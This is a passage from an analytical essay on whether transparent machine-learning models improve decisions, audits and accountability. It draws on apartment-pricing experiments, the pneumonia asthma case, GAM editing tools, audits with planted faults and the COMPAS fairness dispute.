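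However, the margin here is invented, and anyone who has already seen the interval can pick a margin that gives the answer they want. Researchers are supposed to set the margin beforehand, and the tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose one. The registered hypotheses in the apartment experiments were about differences, so there is no registered margin to apply.

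People may also reasonably disagree about the margin. Corliss, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The Most Difference in Means*, point out that doctors might tolerate a larger side effect from the first drug for a disease than from one with several alternatives. They distinguish strong null results, where every plausible effect is negligible, from weak ones, where some plausible effects are not. They propose reporting the largest absolute difference that the data support, so readers can compare it with their own thresholds. For the first apartment experiment, that figure is about $14,000. It doesn't distinguish benefits from harms, though, and the plausible harms here are larger than the plausible benefits.

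Isager and Fitzgerald recommend adding tests of whether an effect is above or below the margin, and they report that this doesn't reduce power or raise error rates. A study of a transparent display could then conclude that the display helps, that it hurts, that its effect is negligible, or that the data are inconclusive. Most studies in this field report only whether the difference was significant, so their null results don't distinguish a negligible effect from inconclusive data.

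The same caution applies to null results that favour transparent models. In the third apartment experiment, visible coefficients did no significant harm, but they may still have done some. In the fourth, the harm was significant only without the warning message. This is weaker evidence for the warning than it seems, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. If the standard errors were about equal with and without the warning, the warning significantly reduced the harm for the original three-bathroom apartment (t of about 2.6) but not for the 350-square-foot one (about 1.3). It is therefore uncertain whether the warning removes the whole disadvantage of visible coefficients.

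### Room for improvement

Even a precise null result may mean only that the study's task left no room for improvement, since a display can't improve decisions that are already as good as the available information allows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to check for this using decision theory.

They begin with an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how features and outcomes go together and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Suppose that this reasoner has the features of a case and the model's prediction. Adding an explanation that is computed from those features and that prediction doesn't improve the reasoner's expected score:

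$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Here $R$ is the ideal reasoner's expected score with the information in the subscript, $X$ is the features, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $Z$ is the explanation. The result holds because the reasoner could have worked out the explanation from what was already on the screen. Guo and colleagues prove it with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more informative. If the features include everything the model uses, the prediction adds nothing for the ideal reasoner either.

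An explanation can therefore only help by compensating for human limits. It may draw attention to a feature that someone overlooked or misread. Even someone who reads the features correctly may choose badly, and the explanation may help them judge whether the prediction is right.

The ideal reasoner is also assumed to know the subject of the decision, such as the market or the disease, and this assumption matters for transparent models. The apartment model's coefficients came from records of past sales, so a participant who doesn't know what a second bathroom is worth in Manhattan can learn something from seeing $350,000 next to it. In this framework, that ignorance is another human limit that the display may correct.

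Guo and colleagues define three quantities. A version of their biopsy example, with invented numbers, illustrates them. A doctor scores 1 for ordering a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for ordering one that finds nothing, and 0.5 for not ordering one. Forty per cent of patients have the disease. Half of all patients have an abnormal X-ray, and 70 per cent of them have the disease, compared with 10 per cent of patients with a normal X-ray.

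Without the X-rays, the best policy is never to order a biopsy, which scores 0.50. An ideal reasoner with the X-rays orders a biopsy only when the X-ray is abnormal, and averages 0.60. A doctor who misreads one in five X-rays, whether normal or abnormal, averages 0.54. Suppose a display highlighting part of the X-ray raises this doctor's average to 0.57.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the example |
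|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | How much the ideal reasoner gains from the features | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value | How much of the information in the features people's decisions don't yet use | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural value | How much people's decisions actually improve with the explanation | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

If the theoretical value is close to zero, the task is a poor test of any explanation. If it is large but the human-complementary value is close to zero, people are already using the information well. For an explanation to have failed at something it could have done, both of these values must be large and the behavioural value must be small. Researchers can estimate the first two values before anyone sees an explanation, using past cases and a sample of people's unaided decisions.

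Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the information available in the text, so there was plenty of room to improve. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points when people saw a heatmap of the words that influenced the model's predictions, and by 8 when they saw similar reviews.

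It also rose by 7 points when they saw a heatmap of random words. The intervals for the real and random heatmaps overlap heavily (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10 points, respectively), so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with how the model worked. Highlighting any words may simply make people read more carefully.

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that almost none of the explanations contained information that people's own judgments didn't already reflect, and they argue that researchers could have predicted the null result by checking for this before the study. But they also stress that an explanation with no new information can help people make better use of the text, so the check makes the null result unsurprising but doesn't prove that no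 explanation could have helped.

The apartment experiments left people considerable room to improve. In the first experiment, people without a model were wrong by an average of $331,000 on the ordinary apartments, and people with the eight-feature black box were wrong by $234,000. The two-feature model's published errors on the same apartments average about $178,000. Someone with the black box could therefore have cut their error by about $56,000 by copying the model's price, and an ideal reasoner with all eight facts would have done at least that well. People with the clear two-feature model were wrong by $233,000, which is $1,000 less than people with the black box.

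Other tests in the paper imply a standard error of about $7,000 for this comparison, so an improvement of up to about $14,000 is still plausible, though that would be only a quarter of the available gain. The COMPAS cases in the experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues are less convincing evidence of failure, because the AI there was not much better than the people it advised.

The size of the gap also suggests that participants needed to learn that the model was better than they were in order to close it, and a list of coefficients doesn't show this. Guo and colleagues note that a plain statement of a model's accuracy, identical for every case, can be more useful than a detailed explanation if it leads people to rely on the model at the right times.

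### What identical predictions hide

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed everyone the same predicted prices so that they could isolate the effect of the display. But this design also meant the study couldn't measure any benefit that would come from changing the predictions, and much of the case for transparent models depends on such benefits.

Suppose someone at the company that supplies the apartment model reads the formula, notices that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, and limits the model to counting one bathroom per bedroom. The predicted price of the real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms falls from $1.19 million to $840,000. It sold for $649,000, so the model's error drops from $541,000 to $191,000. The predicted price of the invented three-bathroom apartment falls from about $1.5 million to about $800,000.

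Every user benefits from this repair, including those who never see the formula. An experiment that showed everyone the corrected prices, half with coefficients and half without, might well find no difference between the groups. That finding would be correct about the effect of displaying the coefficients, but it would not measure the benefit of transparency, because both groups received the corrected prices. The same applies if the company reads the formula and chooses another model, or refuses to use this one for apartments with unusual layouts.

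The researchers used the model's transparency in this way. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they list easier debugging among the remaining reasons to prefer clear models. They had built the model themselves and were looking for a weakness, so their success doesn't show how often other people would find one, but it does show that the fault participants failed to correct was visible in the formula to someone looking for it.

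The experiments also can't test whether people benefit from knowing which features a model uses, because both groups had this knowledge. Every display used arrows to show which features went into the model, and participants had to answer a question about the number of features before they could begin. People with the black box therefore knew what the model left out. Rudin's example of a judge who sees that COMPAS ignores the current charge depends on this knowledge.

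Participants also couldn't decline to use a model, and having any model helped them far more than the choice of display did. If some people would accept a readable model but reject a black box, transparency could greatly improve their decisions just by getting them to use a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues raise this possibility but did not study adoption.

### Participants, stakes and cases

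A null result is also limited by who took part and what they did. Laypeople may not know enough to benefit from a formula. A property valuer would probably see that three bathrooms in 726 square feet don't add $1 million to the price, but someone from another part of the country might think they do.

Some evidence from specialist work is more favourable to transparency. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared transparent and opaque AI assistance for people marking arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in patients' recordings. Transparent assistance improved a score that penalises both missed events and false alarms by 18 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent when people used it to check work they had already done. It also seemed to help people count arousals, but that difference was not significant with the study's number of participants.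 The null result on counts therefore gives little reason to doubt the gain in marking individual events.

This counts against extending the apartment results to every user, but it doesn't establish that expertise made the difference, because the task, the AI and the display also differed. The school and property workers in the study by Bell and colleagues knew their fields, yet on average they did not predict the output of transparent models significantly better than that of black boxes.

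Low stakes are a weaker objection. Participants' pay did not depend on their accuracy, so they had little reason to try hard. Yet people with the clear two-feature model were off by $132,000 on average when they predicted its output, compared with $239,000 for people with the eight-feature black box. They must have paid attention to the coefficients to do this. Higher pay might make everyone more careful, but it would change the comparison only if the extra care helped people with the clear model more than the others.

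The length of the sessions matters more. People learn where a tool fails by using it, and participants in the first experiment had only ten practice apartments. The researchers always put the unusual apartments last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. This kept any loss of trust from affecting the earlier answers, but it also meant that nobody could use the formula to understand a mistake they had already seen. A lender who works with one model for a year might notice several strange predictions and trace them to the same coefficient. Short experiments can't show whether this happens or how long it takes.

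The small number of unusual cases limits the finding of harm more than it limits the null result. The ten ordinary apartments covered a representative range of the model's errors, but the unusual ones all involved errors from a single coefficient.

### Claims that the results refute

Despite these limits, the experiments refute some common claims, including the claim that making a model's internals visible is enough to improve its users' decisions. This claim is general, so one clear counterexample refutes it. In the first apartment experiment, participants could have reduced their errors by at least $56,000, and they read the coefficients well enough to predict the model's output, but their accuracy barely changed.

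Researchers who measure only how well people can simulate a model can't assume that better simulation will lead to better decisions. Compared with the eight-feature black box, the clear two-feature model reduced people's error in simulating the model by $107,000, but reduced their error in predicting the actual price by only $1,000.

The findings also show that displaying a model's internals can harm users, so a designer can't add coefficients to a screen and assume that people who don't need them will lose nothing by seeing them.

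A null result doesn't rule out more specific claims, such as that nurses who know a point score well will notice when it doesn't fit a patient. A hospital that buys the score for this reason would need to test that claim with its own nurses, on patients for whom the score is wrong.

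## Expert auditing and validation

People who act on a model's predictions are not its only readers. Before a hospital or bank adopts a model, it usually carries out some validation, the checks by which it decides whether the model is fit for its purpose. Advocates of transparent models argue that this is where transparency helps most:

1. Auditors examine the whole model, whereas a user looks at one prediction at a time.
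2. By reading a transparent model, auditors can see faults that don't show up in tests on held-out data, the records kept back from training.
3. Auditors can repair those faults before anyone uses the model.

If all three premises are true, patients and defendants benefit from transparency even if they never read the model themselves. The null results from lay users would not count against this benefit, because everyone in the apartment experiments saw the same predictions. That inference is sound, so the argument depends on whether the premises are true and whether auditors need a readable model to do this work.

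### Who examines whole models

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how organisations had used them. Engineers were the main users. They used explanations to debug models and to audit them before release, and few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by a decision. Of the eight deployed uses the paper lists, five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators.

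These interviews support the claim that explanations matter most to specialists, but they count against the first premise. The explanations were local, which means each concerned a single prediction. None of the interviewees reported deploying a global explanation, which describes a model as a whole. The interviews may have missed some teams that do examine whole models, because Bhatt and colleagues had chosen to concentrate on local methods and because a team that reads a GAM's curves isn't using a separate explanation method. Still, engineers can be the main users of explanations without ever examining a whole model.

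Financial firms had the most formal audits. Their data scientists said that internal risk and legal teams had to review every model before deployment, and cited SR 11-7, guidance from American bank regulators. Bhatt and colleagues list three parts of a good validation process: judging whether the model is conceptually sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The firms wanted to use explanations for the first part. However, one check they had in mind was changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output changed a lot, which works on any model, interpretable or not.

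Size also limits what an auditor can read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents the pneumonia GAM, which has 56 terms, and a second GAM that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The second has 3,956 features and more than 4,400 terms. The researchers showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and did not try to examine the whole model. This explains single predictions, but auditors were supposed to go beyond those. For large models, the researchers suggest sorting the terms by importance and reading from the top. If importance means the effect on overall accuracy, a fault that affects few patients will be near the bottom of the list. They also suggest sorting by the largest effect on any one patient, which would help auditors find such faults.

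### Why the pneumonia records were misleading

The pneumonia case is the standard example for the second premise. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

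The project also tried a method that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the project's doctors thought this was probably because patients with asthma received prompt and aggressive treatment, possibly in intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble and get help sooner.

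Some invented figures show how good care can reverse the pattern.

| Patients | Share given intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 90% | 7% | 20% | 8.3% |
| Without asthma | 20% | 5% | 12% | 10.6% |

Asthma patients are more likely to die under either kind of care. But fewer of them die overall, because nearly all of them get intensive care:

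$$0.9 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 8.3\%$$

A model trained on these records learns the overall figures, and held-out records from the same hospitals will show the same ones. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the figure for asthma patients without intensive care, which is 20 per cent. If the hospital follows the model and sends them home, it takes away the care that made their risk look low.

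The model predicts how many patients will die under normal care, which is not what the hospital needs to know. Caruana notes that an insurer estimating future costs does need that prediction and could use the same model without any repair. Whether the asthma pattern is a fault therefore depends on what the model is for, so an auditor has to know its purpose as well as the model itself.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct the asthma term's weight by hand. They also knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they were more worried that the networks had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

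### What the curves revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their GAM on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model has a graph for each of its 46 features and a heat map for each of ten pairs of features. Values above zero on a graph raise the predicted risk, and values below zero lower it. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the model in which the value for asthma was about −0.2 in log odds. This would reduce an average patient's predicted risk from 10.9 per cent to about 9.1 per cent.

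The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the 1990s project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, with no clear difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers then found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because staff had considered these rates normal and entered them as zero.

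The rule learner found the asthma pattern 20 years before the GAM did, and Caruana already knew about it, although people often credit the GAM with the discovery. The patterns for chest pain and lung disease are better evidence that curves reveal unknown faults, but it is unclear why nobody found them in the 1990s. The logistic regression had readable weights, and the team corrected the one for asthma. If those for chest pain and lung disease were also negative, the team overlooked them in a transparent model.

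In the apartment experiments, experts again found a fault by reading a model, since the researchers used the bathroom coefficient to design the three-bathroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to invent this apartment because their sales data contained no unusual apartment that both of their models would misprice by the same large amount. Testing the model on held-out sales would therefore probably not have revealed the error, which supports the second premise.

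Many participants saw the same coefficient and failed to correct for it. The researchers had more expertise, but they were also looking for a weakness. An expert who was busy pricing apartments might have made the same mistake.

### Data scientists and planted faults

A better test of auditing is to plant faults in a model and count how many of them readers find. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) did this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a dataset, a trained model and one of two tools. Six saw the curves of a GAM, and five saw SHAP plots of a black-box model made of many decision trees. Both models used American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

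The researchers first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which caused a spike in predicted income at 38. Filling in missing ages with the average can cause the same problem.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
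|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| The same employer type listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included as two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on 1994 data but meant for use today | 10 |
| Too few cases to show how to improve the model | 8 |

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. People could recognise the last two, which were about the limits of the exercise, without reading a curve. The other four were faults in the data, and participants noticed these only 11 times out of a possible 44. The researchers also asked about each affected feature by name and generously counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or wanting more tests as noticing. Auditors without this prompting would probably notice fewer problems.

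Participants were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some saw a fault and explained it away. One person using the GAM noticed a fault that was clear in the curve, where age 38 had the largest positive effect on income. This participant believed the effect was real and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, again using either the GAM or SHAP. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as people who saw the correct names did. Few in either group mentioned suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. About two thirds of all participants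 rated the model as more ready than not.

Many participants also misread the plots. When the researchers asked what the score axis meant on the plots of individual features, only 1.9 per cent answered accurately and another 7.5 per cent were partly accurate. Nearly half did not understand it at all, and many of the others just repeated its label. These figures combine the results for the two tools.

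The survey gives some support to transparent models. People using the GAM read their plots more accurately and with less mental effort than people using SHAP, and they were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. More experienced people also read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. But the study had no group that tested the model without reading plots, so it can't show whether reading curves is the best way to find these faults.

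The participants were data scientists rather than experts on income, and a labour economist might have done better on some of the problems. But someone without that expertise could still see that it is strange for people to earn much more at 38 than at 37 or 39.

### Selection and hindsight

Planting faults in models lets researchers measure how often audits succeed, which they can't learn from published success stories. Teams usually publish only when they find something, such as a dangerous curve, and a team that misses a fault doesn't know it. Suppose that every model has one serious fault and that every team that finds one publishes it. The same 20 published successes could then come from 22 audits, a success rate of about 90 per cent, or from 200 audits, a rate of 10 per cent.

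Many of the published accounts also describe the same pneumonia model, including those by Weld and Bansal, by Wang and colleagues, and by Caruana in several papers and talks. Caruana's (2022) slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, add heart disease and obstructed airways to the conditions that appear to lower risk. These further faults come from the same records, so they don't show how often auditors succeed with other models.

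The pneumonia faults were harder to find than they seem in hindsight. Caruana says of the asthma rule, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule", and anyone who has heard the explanation will probably agree. But the patterns for chest pain and lung disease were in the same records for about 20 years before anyone reported them.

It can also be hard to tell whether a strange curve is wrong. The pneumonia model's risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, then drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues think the first jump may be real, because many patients retired at around 65, which may have affected their activity, insurance and how soon they sought care. The second jump may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact of the model. The drop after 100 is probably due to the small number of very old patients, although people who live that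 long may be unusually resilient.

An auditor can therefore err by accepting a fault because it has a plausible explanation, as the participant did with the spike at 38, or by removing a true pattern because it looks wrong. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the standard for whether an explanation was right. An organisation that does this has no way to discover that its experts have removed a true pattern.

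Correlated features can also allow an additive model to omit a real cause with little loss of accuracy. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which three features directly affected the outcome. One of the three was almost exactly the square of a fourth feature. An additive model that used the three real causes had a typical error of 0.528. When the researchers replaced one of the causes with the fourth feature, the error was 0.539. Errors varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the first model, even though the second has no curve for one of the causes.

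The curves in both models accurately describe how those models make predictions, so an auditor can rely on them to check whether a model treats asthma as protective. Judging whether a curve is medically wrong is harder, because its shape depends partly on which other features are in the model. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own graphs.

### Repairing a curve

The third premise is that auditors can repair the faults they find. A GAM makes this easy because auditors can change each term without affecting the others. In the pneumonia model, each graph also averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the model's overall level of risk.

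*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, smooth it, drag it up or down, make it rise steadily or delete its effect. The program immediately shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy, overall and for the patients affected, and which groups are over-represented among those patients. It records every edit with a note of the reason, and users can undo their changes.

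Two physicians on the research team used the tool to edit the pneumonia model and a model of sepsis in children. In the pneumonia model, the team deleted the effect of asthma, smoothed the jump in predicted risk at age 86 and removed the drop after age 100. Removing the drop affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000, disproportionately women. It caused the model to misclassify two more patients who had survived, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

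The sepsis model, trained on 26,564 children, showed a small dip in predicted risk at temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had delayed treatment for some of these children while waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The dip might lead a doctor to think such a child was healthier than they were, so the physician flattened it.

A small loss of accuracy is normal after an edit like this, because training had already fitted the model closely to the records. For the same reason, held-out accuracy can't show whether a repair was right. In the invented example, deleting the effect of asthma would raise the predicted risk of asthma patients from 8.3 per cent to about that of other patients, 10.6 per cent. This is an improvement, but still far below the 20 per cent who would die without intensive care. The records may contain too few untreated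 asthma patients to estimate the correct figure, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical. Wang and colleagues call the deletion conservative and say that further experiments are needed.

Auditors must therefore decide which mistakes they would prefer the model to make. The physician who edited the sepsis model raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings, even though many of them were probably measurement errors, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues consider false alarms much riskier in prostate cancer screening, so an editor there might lower the predicted risk instead.

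Experts do not always agree on these decisions. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists who used GAMs at work to try the program on a model of loan repayment. The predicted chance of repayment went up as a borrower's debts rose from zero to 3 per cent of income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debts may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway. One wanted the curve to move in a single direction and thought other features would account for inexperience. The other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts before changing it.

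Some of the seven also had doubts about editing itself. One thought it was more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The edit history would help others catch this, but only if they read it.

Auditors can change a transparent model precisely and see every effect on its predictions, but this doesn't show that the changed model is better for patients. When Wang and colleagues published their paper, a large hospital was going to adapt the edited sepsis model for use, but they had no results from its patients.

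### Finding faults without reading the model

A philosophical objection applies even if all three premises are true. The objection is that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want it only as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If there are other ways to achieve those ends, treating the black box as the problem confuses one possible solution with the problem itself and makes people less likely to consider the alternatives. For an auditor, who aims to find and repair faults before they hurt anyone, the practical question is whether other methods would do this as well as reading the model.

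In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it prevents people from achieving certain purposes, such as making sure a model works for new patients. One alternative he examines is reliabilism, which roughly means trusting a model because it has proved reliable. The pneumonia case shows that it matters what the model is reliable at. The neural networks reliably predicted deaths under existing care, but the hospital would have used their predictions to change that care.

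Auditors have at least three ways to test a black box without inspecting its internal workings. They can compare its predictions with actual outcomes in subgroups, such as women or asthma patients. They can alter an input and see how the prediction changes. They can also test the model on external data, meaning records from other places or times. These methods would have revealed different faults in the pneumonia model.

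| Method | Lower risk with asthma, chest pain or lung disease | Drop in risk after age 100 | No recorded heart rates from 40 to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the curves | Yes, if the reader recognises the pattern as a fault | Yes | Yes, if the reader follows up the odd shape |
| Checking outcomes in subgroups | No, because the predictions match the records | Unlikely, with so few patients | No |
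| Altering inputs | Yes, if the tester tries those conditions | Yes, if the tester tries those ages | Possibly, from the lack of response to changes in this range |
| Using external data | Only if other hospitals treated these patients differently | Only with many more very old patients | Probably, if other hospitals recorded normal rates as numbers |

The best alternative to reading a model is to alter its inputs. Someone could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in real patients' records and checked whether a neural network's predicted risk went down. With only 46 features, they could have done the same for every one, and might have noticed the effects of chest pain and lung disease in the 1990s. This method also works with newer black boxes. Wang and colleagues (2021) report that two black-box models trained on the same data showed the same drop in risk after 100, though they say it was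 harder to detect in those models.

The hospital could also have made a simple repair without changing the model, by entering "no asthma" for every patient when running it. By contrast, Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem. One likely reason is that the model could learn part of the same pattern from correlated features, such as wheezing.

Reading still has the advantage of completeness. In a GAM with no terms for pairs of features, changing "no asthma" to "asthma" alters the log odds by the same amount for every patient, so one graph shows the auditor asthma's full effect in the model. In a neural network, the same change could raise the risk for young patients and lower it for old ones. An average over all patients might hide this, so the tester would have to check combinations of features. There are 1,035 pairs among 46 features,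 and many more groups of three.

Software can do much of this searching. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke. They then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some flaws made the predicted risk too low for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added a sudden step in risk. The AI model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could only submit invented patients and see the predictions.

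It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the flawed models. The only flaw it missed was in a logistic regression, and it found all 12 in the black-box models, which were neural networks and boosted trees. A program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws. These results refute the strong form of the second premise, that auditors have to read a model to find such flaws.

The task was easier than a real audit in some ways, because the instructions told the AI which three kinds of problem to report and most of the planted flaws were large. The AI also raised many false or minor alarms. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described real features of the model that were too small to pass the test, but 164 described problems that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The AI reported at least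 one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. A person would still have to decide which reports mattered. Neither this study nor the one by Kaur and colleagues tested professional auditors, such as a bank's risk team, who would know what a model was for and could spend days on it.

The AI might have missed the asthma pattern. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors, with an effect of 0.29 in log odds, and the effect of asthma in the pneumonia model was only about 0.2. The comparison program reports any established risk factor that lowers the predicted risk on average, so it would have caught the pattern, but only if someone had put asthma on its list of risk factors. Doctors in the 1990s would have listed asthma but might not have thought of chest pain. The program would then have missed chest pain, while anyone reading the GAM would have had the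 chest pain graph in front of them.

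## Accountability and public inspection

An expert audit is worthwhile only if it leads to a better model or a better decision about using one. Accountability, by contrast, means that those responsible for a model must justify it to others who can inspect it, contest it and impose sanctions. It can work even if no prediction improves. For example, a prisoner who demands the reasons for a risk score, checks them and finds the score correct has still held someone to account.

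*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes how Glenn Rodríguez lost his chance of parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He noticed the error only after the decision. He could point to the wrong entry, but he could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret.

With a published point score, people can show whether a data-entry mistake changed a prisoner's risk estimate. Rudin's 2018 paper includes a score that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, adds points for a few other items such as being 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. Suppose a 30-year-old has one prior arrest and gets no points for the other items. His score is 0, which means a risk of 26.9 per cent. If a clerk types 3 arrests instead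 of 1, his score is 1 and his risk is 50.0 per cent. Anyone can redo this sum and see that the mistake nearly doubled the estimate. If he really had 3 arrests and the clerk typed 4, the score would stay the same, and the parole board could show that the mistake had done no harm.

Checking a score this way is simulation, which participants in the apartment experiments found much easier with a very small transparent model. Easier simulation did not lead them to better decisions, but a prisoner or a lawyer needs that skill to contest a score.

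### The dispute over COMPAS

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) at the American news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains their method. The journalists obtained scores from Broward County through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk".

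| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, out of everyone scored | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, out of those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, out of those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, out of those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the second and third rows. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same chance of re-arrest whatever the defendant's race. The fourth row comes fairly close to meeting that standard. Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* explains that a score can't meet both standards when the groups have different re-arrest rates.

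The reason is arithmetical. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is arrested again, $v$ the share of higher-risk labels that turn out to be right, and $s$ the share of re-arrested people who had that label. The share of people wrongly labelled higher risk, out of those not arrested again, is then:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times s$$

If Northpointe had made both $v$ and $s$ exactly 60 per cent for each group, then at the re-arrest rates in the table the score would still have wrongly labelled about 42 per cent of black defendants who were not arrested again, and 26 per cent of white ones. Publishing the formula would not have settled which standard matters more. ProPublica didn't need the formula to find the unequal error rates, because it had the scores and the arrest records.

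Secrecy mattered much more to ProPublica's other evidence. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and later arrests, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. This seemed to show that race affected the score in a way these factors could not explain, but the regression grouped defendants into only three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), and nobody outside the company knew how COMPAS used age.

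Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how the COMPAS score depends on age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which the score falls in a straight line with age. People with no criminal history before their current arrest should have about the lowest possible score for their age. The researchers plotted these lowest scores against age, but found a curve that drops steeply among young adults and then flattens. On their reconstruction, a 26-year-old's raw score is about 0.8 higher than that of a 44-year-old with the same record, although ProPublica's regression treats the two as the same age. Black defendants in Broward County were also younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so the regression may have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

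Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the effect of age from the COMPAS score, then tried to predict the rest from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best method only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. The inference is reasonable, but they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use that also go into the general score, and much of the score remained unexplained. They acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could verify their hypotheses.

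Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description. Rudin and colleagues answered in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), that practitioners and reporters could easily take a printed equation literally. A published point score would have settled this part of the dispute, because anyone could have read how many points each age receives.

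Public inspection would have settled how many inputs COMPAS uses. Its questionnaire has 137 items, and Rudin's 2018 paper argued that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. The company, now trading as equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and don't enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept in their rejoinder that the violence score uses at most 26. At the same assumed error rate, about 75 per cent of forms would have a mistake among the 137 items, but only about 23 per cent would have one among 26.

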